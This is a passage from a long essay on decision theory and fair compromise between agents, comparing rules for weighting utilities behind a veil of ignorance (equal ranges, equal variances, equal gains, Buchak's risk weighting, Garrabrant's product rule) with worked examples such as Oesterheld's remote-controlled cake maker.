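If psychology can't supply a rate, agents can adopt a rule for calculating one from the parties' preferences. The simplest rule assigns 0 to each party's worst outcome and 1 to their best, as we did when Ada and Ben had to choose between grain and trout. The chooser must know each party's best and worst possible outcomes, but needn't know how likely any outcome is or who controls what. The rule fails for an agent whose utility has no upper limit, such as one that values each additional paperclip as much as the last.

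It can also be a bad deal for some of the parties. Oesterheld describes a compromise between a beggar and a millionaire with different preferences. If their range-scaled utilities count equally, the millionaire must devote half of her resources to what the beggar wants and gets little in return.

Oesterheld also has an example in which the agents are equally powerful, which avoids the possible objection that the millionaire is just rich and that a fair compromise ought to require some sacrifice from her. One agent, whom we can call Ines, cares mostly about a single great prize that is rarely attainable. The other, Jonah, divides all states of the world into good and bad, and most decisions affect how likely a good state is.

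Suppose the two will face 100 decisions, and in each one they can help either Ines or Jonah. Ines can get her prize in only 4 of the decisions. Helping her is worth 1 to her in those 4 and 0.1 in the other 96. Helping Jonah always raises his chance of a good state by a half, so it is worth 0.5 to him. Each of the two controls 50 decisions, including 2 of the 4 in which Ines can get her prize.

Without a compromise, Ines helps herself 50 times and gets 2 × 1 + 48 × 0.1 = 6.8, while Jonah gets 50 × 0.5 = 25. If they maximise the sum of their range-scaled utilities, they help Ines in the 4 decisions where she can win her prize and Jonah in the other 96. Ines then gets 4 and Jonah gets 48. Ines gets 2.8 less than she would without the compromise, so she has no reason to take part.

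Oesterheld concludes that equal ranges are less neutral than they seem. Someone who knows that the rule favours people like him has a selfish reason to accept it, so his acceptance is poor evidence that people like Ines will accept it too. This is a serious problem if the compromise depends on the parties' decisions being correlated.

#### Equal variances

The second method rescales the utilities so that every party's has the same *variance*. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and it measures how much a party's utility usually varies with what is chosen. To calculate it, the chooser must know which decisions will come up and how often. If Ines's prize becomes attainable more often, her utility varies more, so she gets a lower weight. Oesterheld calls this approach a promising line of research and cites Owen Cotton-Barratt's result that, under certain assumptions,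 equalizing the variances is the only way to give all the parties the same voting power.

In the example, Ines's utility usually varies less than Jonah's. The variance between the two options, averaged over all 100 decisions, is 0.0124 for her and 0.0625 for him. Multiplying her utilities by about 2.2 makes the variances equal. Helping her in an ordinary decision then counts as 0.22, which is still less than Jonah's 0.5, so every decision goes the same way as before and the compromise is still not worthwhile for Ines.

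#### Equal gains

Oesterheld proposes choosing the weights so that everyone expects to gain equally from the compromise. To do this, the chooser must know what each party would get without an agreement, which depends on who controls which resources.

Ines and Jonah can both gain if her utility has a weight of 5. An ordinary decision then adds 0.5 to the weighted total whichever of them it helps, so they can divide those decisions as they like without changing the total. Suppose they help Ines in 37 of the 96 ordinary decisions and in all 4 where she can win her prize.

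| Method | Weight on Ines's utility (Jonah's is 1) | Ines gets | Jonah gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compromise | – | 6.8 | 25 |
| Equal ranges | 1 | 4 | 48 |
| Equal variances | 2.2 | 4 | 48 |
| Equal gains | 5 | 7.7 | 29.5 |

Ines gains 0.9, which counts as 4.5 with her weight of 5, and Jonah also gains 4.5.

This result requires both a weight of exactly 5 and an agreement on how to break ties, because any lower weight gives all the ordinary decisions to Jonah and any higher weight gives them all to Ines. Oesterheld notices the same problem in his full, three-player cake example. If the players already know who owns which cakes, no set of weights reliably makes all of them better off, because each flavour goes entirely to whoever has the highest weighted utility for it.

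Equal gains also require a common unit, since we can't tell whether two gains are equal without one. But a mistake about the unit does less harm here than in a plain sum. Suppose Clara owns three vanilla cakes and Dan owns one strawberry cake. On the original scales, each gains 1.5 units if Clara swaps two and a half vanilla cakes for the strawberry one. If we multiply Dan's utilities by 8, equal gains require her to give him only one and a third vanilla cakes. Dan's share of the gains shrinks, but both still prefer the swap to keeping what they had. Maximising the plain sum with Dan's utilities multiplied by 8 would give him all four cakes and leave Clara with nothing. John Nash's bargaining rule, which multiplies the parties' gains together, needs no common unit.

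The baseline for measuring a party's gain is less clear. It could be no compromise at all, or a compromise that everyone joins except that party. Oesterheld also suggests making gains proportional to the resources that each value system contributes, since otherwise an agent whose values are already well represented has little reason to join. Because the gains are expected gains, the weights may change when the agents learn more.

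The method also departs from Harsanyi's idea in a way I think is important. An observer who might turn out to be the beggar or the millionaire has no reason to protect the millionaire's starting position, and asks only what each would gain from the money, wherever it came from. The equal-gains method measures gains from what people already control, which is sensible if they must agree to the compromise voluntarily. But then the weights reflect bargaining power as well as preferences, and we can no longer justify them by appeal to a veil of ignorance.

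### Disability and the observer's weights

Harsanyi's approach can have the uncomfortable consequence of favoring people who benefit more from resources. Roemer (2002), in *Egalitarianism against the Veil of Ignorance*, points out that Harsanyi's argument allows a family of social rankings. He uses further information and a neutrality axiom to select one, which recommends transferring resources from disabled people to able-bodied people. Moreno-Ternero and Roemer (2008), in *The Veil of Ignorance Violates Priority*, complete Harsanyi's model with information that allows objective comparisons between persons, and find that it conflicts with giving priority to less able people when distributing wealth.

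Suppose an able-bodied person gets a utility of $2\sqrt{m}$ from $m$ thousand dollars, and a disabled person gets $\sqrt{m}$, because the disability prevents them from enjoying many things money can buy. If they split 100 thousand dollars equally, their utilities are about 14.1 and 7.1, for a total of 21.2. The total is highest, at about 22.4, when the able-bodied person has 80 thousand and the disabled person has 20 thousand. An observer with an even chance of being either person would therefore choose this split over the equal one, even though it lowers the disabled person's utility from 7.1 to 4.5.

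Each extra dollar is worth less to someone who already has more, so this may seem wrong. Broome explains that economists such as Alfred Marshall and A. C. Pigou used the diminishing value of money to argue that utilitarianism favours equality. But they also needed to assume that everyone benefits from wealth in the same way, which is false.

Changing the units would avoid this result, but only by discarding the information that the able-bodied person gets twice as much out of any given sum. If we scale both people's utilities to run from 0 with no money to 1 with all of it, their functions become identical, and the best division is 50 thousand each. Someone who thinks the observer should use real facts about how much people benefit can't discard those facts just because the result is unpleasant. The alternatives are to stop adding up utilities and give more weight to people who are badly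 off, or to give up the veil as a guide to fair distribution, as Roemer does.

According to Virginia Tech's *Michael Moehler Publishes on Impartiality and Prioritarianism* (2016), Moehler argues that the veil does not generally lead away from priority for the worse off, and that the ideal of impartiality it expresses is essentially the same as Kant's. This is compatible with Roemer's result, which depends on how one completes Harsanyi's particular version of the veil. In the example, the transfer requires both the two-to-one difference in benefit and an observer who cares only about the average. An observer who worried more about turning out to be the disabled person would leave that person with more than $20,000.

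## Choosing an attitude to the risk of who one turns out to be

Suppose that Ada's and Ben's utilities are already on a common scale and that the chooser has an even chance of being either of them. One policy would give Ada a utility of 9 and Ben 1, and another would give them 4 each. The chooser must still decide how much to worry about turning out to be Ben.

| Rule | 9 for Ada, 1 for Ben | 4 each | With Ben at 1, the unequal policy wins if Ada gets |
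|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 5 | 4 | more than 7 |
| Rank-weighted | 3 | 4 | more than 13 |
| Geometric mean | 3 | 4 | more than 16 |
| Maximin | 1 | 4 | no amount is enough |

*Maximin* scores a policy by its lowest utility. The *geometric mean* of two utilities is the square root of their product. The *rank-weighted* rule takes the lowest utility and adds any gain above it, multiplied by a weight smaller than the chance of that gain. Here a gain with a chance of 1/2 gets a weight of 1/4, so the policy with utilities 1 and 9 scores 1 + 8/4 = 3.

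### Harsanyi's case for the average

Harsanyi treated not knowing who one is as ordinary uncertainty, so his observer satisfies the vNM conditions and goes by the average.

This allows for caution about money, as with the observer whose utility was the square root of income. But the 9, the 1 and the 4 are already utilities. If they come from the observer's own choices between lotteries, the observer would take an even chance of 9 or 1 over a certain 4. On Harsanyi's view, adding more caution would count it twice. Anyone who prefers the equal policy must therefore reject one of the vNM conditions or say that the numbers measure something else.

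Rawls objected to applying one person's reasoning to a whole society. If Ada gambles and loses, she is at least the person who could have won. If a society chooses the unequal policy, Ben gets 1 and someone else gets the 9. Chung (2022), in *When utilitarianism dominates justice as fairness*, asks why Ada cannot make the same complaint about the equal policy, which gives her 5 less. Rawls answers that the better off depend on everyone's willing cooperation and had no prior claim to their advantages. That may be true of members of one society, but it is much less clear that it is true of strangers who have never cooperated.

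### Rawls's refusal to use probabilities

Without probabilities, Rawls's choosers can't calculate an average, so he had them use maximin instead.

However, not knowing the probabilities is not enough to get this result. Savage's rule also uses no probabilities, and it tells one to minimise the largest regret one might have. The largest regret is 5 units under the equal policy, if one turns out to be Ada, and only 3 under the unequal policy, if one turns out to be Ben, so the rule favours the unequal policy. Hurwicz's rule takes a weighted average of the best and worst outcomes, and it also favours the unequal policy if the best outcome has a weight above 3/8.

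*Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Buchak 2017) sets out two further conditions Rawls had for using maximin. The choosers must not care much about getting more than they can guarantee themselves, and the other options must carry a risk of something much worse. In our example, someone who hardly cared about getting more than 4 would not assign the better position a utility of 9. Rawls can avoid this problem because he distributes *primary goods*, such as income and liberties, instead of utility. If the numbers are incomes, a person might well care little about the difference between 4 and 9, but then we no longer have a rule for combining utilities.

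Harsanyi called maximin "highly irrational", and it is extreme. It would forbid raising 99 people from 4 to 9 if doing so lowered one other person from 4 to 3.9. A person who never drove anywhere for fear of an accident would be making a similar mistake.

When one policy is better for everyone, a chooser can select it without probabilities or any particular attitude to risk, so we do not need to choose between the rules. In Chung's model of an economy where people differ in productivity, everyone has higher well-being under utilitarianism than under Rawls's principles if the differences are large enough. This is possible because Rawls's principles regulate primary goods, so they need not produce the highest well-being even for the worst off.

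### Buchak's reasonable caution

Buchak defends a position between Harsanyi's and Rawls's. Put the possible utilities in order from the lowest, $u_1$, to the highest, $u_n$, and let $p_k$ be the chance of getting at least $u_k$. The *risk-weighted expected utility* is

$$u_1+r(p_2)(u_2-u_1)+\dots+r(p_n)(u_n-u_{n-1}).$$

The function $r$ sets the weight given to a gain that has probability $p$. If $r(p)=p$, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If $r(p)=0$ for every $p$ below 1, it gives maximin. Buchak uses $r(p)=p^2$ as an example of a cautious attitude, which gives the 3 in the table.

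She argues that to put a single value on a gamble, people need more than how good and how likely each outcome is. They must also decide how far to let good results in some cases make up for bad results in others. Taking the average is one way to do this, but she sees no reason to think it is the only rational way.

If many attitudes to risk are rational, we need a way to choose one behind the veil. Buchak's principle is to assume that other people have the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable, unless we know otherwise. Suppose an acquaintance has hurt a shoulder, and you cannot tell whether it is a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would greatly relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle agonising. Ice would do nothing for a spasm but would slightly relieve a pulled muscle. You might risk heat on yourself, but Buchak thinks you should use ice on your acquaintance unless you know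 that they would take the risk or that a pulled muscle is very unlikely. Choosing an ice cream for someone is different, because there is no default flavour. Behind the veil, her principle gives extra weight to people who are worse off than others, while still giving some weight to everyone.

It is less clear that Buchak's principle applies to an agent using the veil to decide its own policy, since the agent is not choosing for someone else, as a person treating another's shoulder is. If the agent knows its own attitude to risk, then under the principle it should use that attitude, whether or not it is cautious.

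#### When the results are uncertain

Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, shows what can go wrong when a policy's effects are uncertain. In his example, a fair coin determines how three policies affect two people, Cat and Dan. Everyone uses $r(p)=p^2$.

| Policy | Heads: Cat, Dan | Tails: Cat, Dan | Value to Cat, to Dan | Value of the distribution on heads, on tails | Value behind the veil |
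|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 24, 32 | 56, 32 | 32, 32 | 26, 38 | 30 |
| Y | 32, 32 | 56, 24 | 38, 26 | 32, 32 | 30 |
| Z | 52, 24 | 24, 52 | 31, 31 | 31, 31 | 31 |

A chooser behind the veil is equally likely to be Cat on heads, Dan on heads, Cat on tails or Dan on tails. Policies X and Y both offer utilities of 24, 32, 32 and 56, in some order, and the chooser values this gamble at 30. Policy Z offers 24, 24, 52 and 52, which the chooser values at 31, so the chooser picks Z.

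But Cat and Dan each value X at 32 and Z at 31, so in choosing Z the chooser goes against what everyone wants. Z is also certain to turn out worse than Y, because however the coin lands, the chooser's own rank-weighted rule scores the resulting distribution at 32 under Y and 31 under Z.

This happens because only the list of possible utilities matters behind the veil, not which of them go to the same person or occur together. A plain average gives the same answer whether we average over the people or the coin first, but with a rank-weighted rule the order matters. Nebel finds that evaluating each possible distribution first can still go against everyone's preferences. Evaluating each person's prospects first can still select a policy that is worse however the coin lands.

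Buchak considers only policies with known results, so she could limit her rule to those. But an agent that must choose a policy before it knows what the world is like cannot limit the rule in this way. I think this makes Nebel's example especially damaging if we want to use Buchak's rule for updateless agents.

Weithman's objection about class sizes concerns the probabilities that Buchak puts into $r$, not her caution. Suppose the unequal policy gives 9 to some share $p$ of the population and 1 to the rest. It scores $1+8p^2$, which exceeds 4 only if $p$ is above about 0.61. To find $p$ for a whole society, the choosers might have to predict what wages would attract enough firefighters and teachers, which depends on how individuals value income and leisure. Under maximin, they would only need to know how well the worst-off group does.

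### Disliking unknown chances

So far, the chooser has known that the chances are even. Stefánsson (2019), in *Ambiguity Aversion behind the Veil of Ignorance*, considers choosers who are unsure of their chances. Suppose you win 10 dollars if a coin lands heads. You know that one coin is fair. Another has either two heads or two tails, and you have no idea which. Many people would pay more to bet on the fair coin, even if they think heads is equally likely with either. Economists call this preference for known chances *ambiguity aversion*.

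The equal policy in our example involves no ambiguity, because the chooser gets 4 either way. The unequal policy does if the chooser is unsure how likely they are to be Ada. A simple cautious rule, which is not Stefánsson's own, is to judge a policy by its expected utility under the least favourable chances the chooser takes seriously. If the chance of being Ada could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, the unequal policy gets 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.4, which is worse than the equal policy's 4. If the range is only 0.45 to 0.55, it gets 4.6, which is better.

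Stefánsson argues that ambiguity aversion is a form of risk aversion, so if we follow Buchak in assuming that choosers are as cautious as is reasonable, we should let them dislike ambiguity too. He derives a form of egalitarianism that differs from Harsanyi's, Rawls's and Buchak's views. He finds that the veil supports neither standard utilitarianism nor the priority view unless we assume that rational people are indifferent to ambiguity. He allows that one could respond by giving the choosers precise probabilities, or by concluding that the veil is too sensitive to such assumptions to settle the matter.

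The comparison with the coins is also questionable. The strange coin has either two heads or two tails, and you could find out which by looking at it. But no one drew lots to decide whether the chooser would be Ada, so there may be no hidden chance for the chooser to be uncertain about.

### Accidents of birth and life chances

The rules so far treat uncertainty about who one is the same way as uncertainty about what will happen to one. Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2009), in *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem*, separate the two. An *identity lottery* ("accidents of birth") determines which person the observer becomes, and an *outcome lottery* ("life chances") determines what then happens in society.

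Suppose Ada and another person both need a medicine that cannot be divided. Whoever gets it has a utility of 9, and the other has 1. We could give it to Ada outright or toss a coin for it. Harsanyi's observer has an even chance of 9 or 1 either way, and so is indifferent. In a 1967 objection to Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, the economist Peter Diamond argued that a fair-minded person could prefer the coin in a case like this, since it gives both people a chance. Harsanyi replied that "the great lottery of (pre-)life" had already given everyone an equal chance of being either person.

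Grant and colleagues keep the principle of acceptance. They also keep *independence*, the vNM condition about mixing the same third lottery into two others. But they apply it to each individual only for outcome lotteries, and to the observer directly only for identity lotteries. The observer's ranking then has the form

$$V(z,\ell)=\sum_i z_i\,\phi_i\big(U_i(\ell)\big),$$

which differs from Harsanyi's sum only in the increasing function $\phi_i$ around each person's expected utility.

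Let $\phi_i$ be the square root for both people. Giving Ada the medicine is worth

$$0.5\sqrt9+0.5\sqrt1=2.$$

If we toss a coin, each person's expected utility is 5, so the policy is worth $\sqrt5$, or about 2.24. The observer therefore prefers to toss the coin. To this observer, 9 for Ada and 1 for Ben is as good as 4 for each of them.

Harsanyi's sum returns only if the observer is indifferent between identity lotteries and outcome lotteries, which makes every $\phi_i$ a straight line. This indifference also hides differences in people's attitudes to risk. If Ada is more comfortable with gambles than Ben, an observer might prefer to face a gamble as Ada. The formula can represent this preference by giving Ada and Ben different functions $\phi_i$. If the observer does not care who faces comparable risks, the functions must be the same.

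We have good reason to distinguish the two kinds of lottery, because Ben really might get the medicine if we toss a coin for it, but he has no chance if we give it to Ada and tell him that he might have been her. But an observer who prefers the coin may not want to accept the result. Once the coin has landed in Ada's favour, giving her the medicine is again worth 2 and tossing again is worth 2.24. To avoid tossing forever, the observer must take into account that Ben has already had a chance.

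The original draw for the plots was an outcome lottery, since Ada and Ben knew who they were but not where they would farm. Each of them could average over the plots even if an observer who might be either farmer should not average over the two people.

### Maximising the product

Garrabrant's rule is to maximise the expected logarithm of expected utility,

$$\sum_i p_i\log U_i(\ell),$$

where $p_i$ is the chance of being person $i$. This is the same formula with a logarithm as $\phi_i$. With equal chances, it gives the same ranking as the product of people's expected utilities, so our unequal policy scores 9 × 1 = 9 and our equal policy 4 × 4 = 16.

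He arrives at it by asking whether one policy can satisfy both a utilitarian, who judges policies by average utility, and an egalitarian, who judges them by the lowest expected utility. Suppose we know the chance of being each person and have a zero point for each person's utility, but have no common unit. If we can use lotteries and everyone can have a utility above zero at once, then we can choose units on which the utilitarian and the egalitarian can both endorse the same policy.

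In our example, the best policy by Garrabrant's rule is a lottery with a 4/15 chance of the unequal outcome and an 11/15 chance of the equal one. Ada then expects about 5.33 and Ben 3.2, for a product of about 17.1. Now choose new units so that each of them expects exactly 1:

| | Ada | Ben | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal policy | 1.69 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Equal policy | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
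| Lottery | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

No policy has a higher average or a higher minimum than the lottery. This works in general because the logarithm of a number near 1 changes at almost the same rate as the number itself. If moving slightly away from the policy that maximizes the average logarithm could raise the average, it could also raise the average logarithm, which is impossible.

The product rule is John Nash's bargaining solution if each person's zero point is what they would get without an agreement. It solves the problem of the arbitrary unit. If we multiply Ben's utilities by 10, the average and maximin both reverse their rankings of the original two policies, but the product rule keeps its ranking because both products become 10 times as large.

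However, the ranking now depends on where we set the zero point. If we add 10 to everyone's utilities, the unequal policy scores 19 × 11 = 209 and the equal one 14 × 14 = 196, so the ranking reverses. Garrabrant suggests looking for a default world that would leave everyone with at least zero. If that default is what people would get without an agreement, the result will again depend on their bargaining power.

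#### Mixing and the vNM conditions

The rule also violates the independence condition. An agent that satisfies the vNM conditions never strictly prefers a lottery between two outcomes to both outcomes. But Garrabrant's rule ranks the lottery between the equal policy and the unequal one above both policies.

He accepts this and illustrates it with a married couple. Alice wants to live in Atlanta and Bob in Boston. Bob feels more strongly, so they would choose Boston if those were the only options. But Bob has an 80 percent chance of being offered a job in California, which he would much prefer to either city. They agree to move to California if he gets the offer and to Atlanta if he doesn't, because this plan already gives Bob so much of what he wants. If the offer falls through, they stick to the plan, even though they would have chosen Boston had there never been a job in California.

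A commenter objects that this couple still satisfies the vNM conditions if we let their utility function depend on whether Bob got the offer. This works, but the couple must then value living in Atlanta differently because of a job that is no longer available.

#### Joining the rule to updateless choice

*Geometric UDT* applies Nash's bargaining rule to hypotheses about what people value. The zero point for each hypothesis is the expected utility, by that hypothesis's values, that an agent would achieve if it updated on evidence in the ordinary way. The geometric UDT agent chooses the policy that maximizes the product of the gains above these zero points.

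Unlike Garrabrant, Demski claims that this agent satisfies the vNM conditions, since it maximises expected utility under the fair prior that the bargain produces.

The proposal has trouble if two hypotheses imply exactly opposite preferences, because any gain under one is a loss under the other. If we rule out losses, both gains are zero, so the whole product is zero and the agent is indifferent to any gain under a third hypothesis. A commenter also points out that two losses multiply to a positive number. Losses of 10 each give a product of 100, which is more than the 25 from gains of 5 each, so the agent must exclude policies that fall below the zero points.

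### What groups choose in the laboratory

From the 1980s, the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer had groups of students choose a rule for distributing income before a random draw gave each student an income class. The groups discussed four rules: maximise the lowest income (maximin), maximise the average, maximise the average subject to a guaranteed minimum, or maximise the average subject to a limit on the gap between highest and lowest. Each student was paid according to their group's rule and the class they drew. Most groups chose the average with a guaranteed minimum, and very few chose maximin. In a 2010 experiment, Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch compared choices behind a veil with choices between ordinary gambles. Men and women both responded to the risk, but only the women also showed more concern for equality when their choices affected other people. These experiments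 show what people choose, which may differ from what they ought to choose. The students also kept their own tastes, so the veil was thin.

Kariv and Zame (2008) give another reason for caution in *Piercing the Veil of Ignorance*. They prove that people's choices behind the veil follow from their ordinary attitudes to risk and to other people's incomes, under certain assumptions, including that people are neither too spiteful nor too altruistic. Suppose Ada thinks that getting 9 while Ben gets 1 is as good as getting 9 while he gets nothing, and that getting 1 while Ben gets 9 is as good as getting 3 while he gets nothing. Behind the veil, she should treat the unequal policy, which gives one of them 9 and the other 1, as an even gamble between 9 and 3 for herself. If her attitudes to risk and to Ben's income are matters of taste, her choice behind the veil is too, and a survey of other people's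 tastes can't show that she is mistaken.

### Whether an updateless agent has a choice

McAllister's formula assumes expected utility, which updatelessness alone does not require. An updateless agent already averages over its prior, so if the prior leaves open which party the agent is, the formula seems to allow no further attitude to risk.

The counterfactual mugging shows that the assumption matters. Treat dollars as utilities. Paying has a worst outcome of −100 and refusing always gives 0, so an agent that used maximin would refuse, even if it ignored what it had learned about the coin. With $r(p)=p^2$, paying is worth

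$$-100+0.25\times10{,}100=2{,}425,$$

so an agent that used Buchak's rule would pay.

A common argument for independence is that agents who violate it make plans and then want to change them, which can cost them money. The economist Peter Hammond showed in 1988 that independence follows if an agent always carries out its plans and always bases its decisions only on what can still happen. An updateless agent rejects the second condition. It pays Omega because of what would have happened on heads, even though heads is no longer possible. It can therefore stick to its plans without satisfying independence.

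Wei Dai raised a related doubt in *Indexical Uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* in 2009, about two months before he set out updateless decision theory. He said that independence did not seem to make sense for indexical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about who, where or when one is, so expected utility might not apply to it. His new theory still used expected utility for uncertainty about mathematics, but he called this a temporary placeholder.

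A critic has replied that an updateless agent can still satisfy independence when it chooses between whole policies. That seems right, but it shows only that the agent can use expected utility, not that it has a reason to. McAllister's formula is also less restrictive than it looks. Its utility function scores a complete account of how all the worlds unfold, so an agent that cares about fairness between branches can include that concern in its utilities. An agent that only wants to maximize paperclips would have no such concern.

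How freely an agent can choose her attitude to risk depends on which veil she is behind. If Ada wants grain in every branch, her preferences over lotteries already determine how to weigh a good harvest in one branch against a bad one in another. If she satisfies the vNM conditions and then takes the geometric mean of her utilities, she will turn down gambles that she prefers. But if she might have wanted trout, those preferences don't determine how to weigh a branch in which she wants grain against one in which she wants trout. She can then use the average, the product or the minimum without contradicting her existing preferences.

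## Computing the policy chosen in advance

Once the chooser has settled on the chances, the common scale and an attitude to risk, finding the best policy is arithmetic. But the chooser's chances depend on when they are assessed, and assessing them at a different time can change which policy is best.

### The remote-controlled cake maker

Oesterheld describes two agents and a distant machine that can make only one flavour of cake, strawberry or vanilla. On day one the agents don't know which. On day two they find out, and each can press one of two buttons. The first sends 1 unit of cake to the agent who presses it, and the second sends 1.2 units to the other agent. The agents can't communicate, but they reason so similarly about compromises that they will settle on the same one.

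Agent 1 likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and agent 2 has the opposite taste:

$$u_1=2s_1+v_1\qquad\text{and}\qquad u_2=s_2+2v_2,$$

where $s$ and $v$ are the amounts of each flavour that an agent receives. (Oesterheld's formula for agent 2 has $s_1$ where it should have $s_2$.) If the flavours are equally likely, each agent's situation on day one mirrors the other's, so equal weights on these scales are the obvious choice. Both agents know their own tastes, so the veil is thin.

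| Policy | Strawberry: agent 1, agent 2 | Vanilla: agent 1, agent 2 | Expected utility for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compromise: send cake to yourself | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 1.5 |
| Always send cake to the other | 2.4, 1.2 | 1.2, 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Maximise $u_1+u_2$ | 4.4, 0 | 0, 4.4 | 2.2 |

To get the last row, suppose the machine makes strawberry. Agent 1 adds 2 to the sum by sending cake to itself and 1.2 by sending it to agent 2. Agent 2 adds 1 by sending cake to itself and 1.2 × 2 = 2.4 by sending it to agent 1. So both send their cake to agent 1, who gets 2.2 units, worth 4.4. If the machine makes vanilla, both send their cake to agent 2 for the same reason. On day one, both agents prefer this policy to the other two.

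On day two they learn that the machine makes vanilla. The policy now gives agent 1 nothing and agent 2 a utility of 4.4, whereas without a compromise they would have had 1 and 2. Oesterheld suggests that weights of 2:1 in agent 1's favour might seem more natural at this point, and equalising the variances would also produce them. The agents would then maximise

$$2u_1+u_2=2v_1+2v_2.$$

A unit of vanilla counts the same whoever eats it, so each agent presses the button that sends more cake. Agent 1 gets 1.2 and agent 2 gets 2.4, and both are better off than without a compromise.

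If the agents always wait for the flavour and then set the weights, they follow the policy in the second row of the table, which gives each an expected utility of 1.8 before the flavour is known. With strawberry, for example, the weights would be 1:2 and the utilities 2.4 and 1.2. Compared with equal weights, agent 1 gains 1.2 when the machine makes vanilla and loses 2 when it makes strawberry. Agent 2 has the same gain and loss with the flavours swapped, so each agent loses 0.4 on average.

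This is an instance of a general result. If the agents maximise the same weighted sum in every situation, with positive weights, no other policy can be better for both in advance, because it would have a higher expected weighted sum. Conversely, if they can use lotteries, any policy for which no alternative is better for both in advance maximises a single weighted sum in every situation. Resetting uses weights of 2:1 for vanilla and 1:2 for strawberry, so some other policy had to be better for both.

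The result assumes that the agents share the same probabilities, as Ngo's two farmers, who disagreed about the weather, did not.

### A forecast of vanilla

Now suppose the agents already know on day one that there is a 90 percent chance of vanilla. Their tastes and buttons are the same as before.

| Policy | Agent 1 expects | Agent 2 expects |
|---|---|---|
| No compromise | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Equal weights | 0.44 | 3.96 |
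| Weights of 2:1, fixed in advance | 1.52 | 2.16 |
| Weights reset on day two | 1.32 | 2.28 |

Under equal weights, agent 1 gets 4.4 if the machine makes strawberry, but that now happens only a tenth of the time. Agent 1 would be better off with no compromise, even before it learns the flavour. If $p$ is the chance of vanilla, agent 1 gains from equal weights only if

$$4.4(1-p)>p+2(1-p),$$

which means that $p$ must be below about 71 percent.

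Fixing weights of 2:1 in advance is better for both agents than no compromise. If the machine makes vanilla, they send cake to each other, and if it makes strawberry, agent 1 gets all of it. Agent 2 would rather reset the weights on day two, but resetting is wasteful, because on day one the agents could instead agree to a lottery with a 5/27 chance of using equal weights and a 22/27 chance of using 2:1. Agent 1 would then expect the same 1.32 as from resetting, and agent 2 would expect about 2.49 instead of 2.28.

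The weights needn't be exact. The policy is the same as under equal weights if agent 1's weight is between 0.6 and about 1.67 times agent 2's, and the same as under 2:1 weights if the ratio is between about 1.67 and 2.4. The agents need only choose between these ranges, and a forecast can give them reason to move from one to the other.

Harsanyi's observer would ignore the forecast. With an even chance of being either agent, the observer values equal weights at (0.44 + 3.96)/2 = 2.2, fixed weights of 2:1 at 1.84 and no compromise at 1.5. Even if vanilla is certain, equal weights are still worth (0 + 4.4)/2 = 2.2. A thick veil therefore supports equal weights whatever the agents know about the machine, while a thin veil supports them only if the flavour is uncertain enough. However, the thick veil requires agent 1 to reason as if it might have been agent 2. The observer also needs another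 source for the common scale, since a forecast of vanilla ends the symmetry that made equal weights the obvious choice.

### How far back to go

The two agents could choose a policy from the standpoint of day one, but in most disagreements it is less clear which earlier moment to use. Lukas Gloor discusses this problem in CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*. MSR stands for multiverse-wide superrationality, an earlier name for the cooperation between distant agents that Oesterheld proposed.

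Gloor imagines sharing a pizza with his brother. Ordinarily each would get half, but Gloor is hungrier and likes pizza more. If they had made a rule before knowing who would be hungrier, they might have agreed to give that person a larger share. Suppose half a pizza is worth 6 to the hungrier brother and 4 to the other, while giving the hungrier brother three quarters is worth 9 to him and leaves the other with a quarter worth 2. Before either knows which brother he will be, the equal split is worth 5 on average and the unequal split is worth 5.5. Updateless brothers would therefore choose the unequal split.

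If the brothers differ only because one skipped lunch, they could have made this agreement at breakfast. A lifelong love of pizza is harder to deal with. Gloor points out that it comes from genes or experiences that could have gone the other way, but the brothers may never have been able to discuss pizza before their tastes differed. To treat those tastes as unknown, they would have to imagine a moment that never occurred, which requires a thick veil.

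One possible starting point is when a person first understood decision theory well enough to see the benefits of being updateless, since they at least had definite beliefs then. However, two people may have reached that point at different times. Suppose agent 2 reached it before the forecast of vanilla and uses equal weights, while agent 1 reached it afterwards and uses 2:1. If the machine makes vanilla, agent 1 sends its cake to agent 2 and expects some in return, but agent 2 keeps its own, so agent 1 gets nothing even though both are following a policy they chose in advance.

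A more extreme option is to go back to a *logical prior*, which assigns probabilities even to logical and mathematical facts that one could work out by thinking. Suppose the machine makes vanilla if some distant digit of pi is even. The digit is the same on both days, and an agent with a fast enough computer could find it immediately. An agent that chooses by a logical prior would still treat the flavours as equally likely. In cooperation between distant agents, using such a prior would mean forgetting even what one could deduce about how easy it is to benefit different values. Gloor admits to not understanding how such priors would work.

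Gloor also doubts that distant agents can compromise in this way. Even people who have thought little about the matter probably have a rough idea of whether their values would benefit. If someone commits because they expect to gain, their commitment is no evidence that people who expect to lose will commit too. With a 90 percent chance of vanilla, agent 2 might be enthusiastic about equal weights, but it can't infer that agent 1 is. Gloor does think it may be reasonable to commit now to honouring any past commitment that, on further reflection, would have been rational to make.

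Oesterheld is less worried that agents will learn enough to change the weights much. To do so, an agent would need to know what decisions its counterparts face throughout a vast universe and how those decisions affect different values. Even if it found that a compromise was bad for its values nearby, the compromise might still be good for them elsewhere.

Oesterheld adds that any information that would shift the weights considerably is potentially harmful, so agents should become updateless before they come across it. For example, in the cake maker case, suppose a forecast will give either vanilla or strawberry a 90 percent chance, with equal probability. If the agents wait for the forecast and then fix weights of 2:1 in favour of whoever it disfavours, each expects (1.52 + 2.16)/2 = 1.84. If they commit to equal weights before they see it, each expects 2.2.

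### Letting circumstances assign the roles

A policy can give different instructions to parties in different circumstances, which sometimes solves a problem that identical instructions can't. In another of Oesterheld's examples, a trillionaire writes to 20 people who can't communicate with one another. If exactly five reply, each of the five gets a billion dollars, and otherwise no one gets anything. If they all reason alike and nothing distinguishes them, their best option is for each to reply with probability 1/4. The chance of exactly five replies is then about 20 percent, so each person has about a 5 percent chance of winning.

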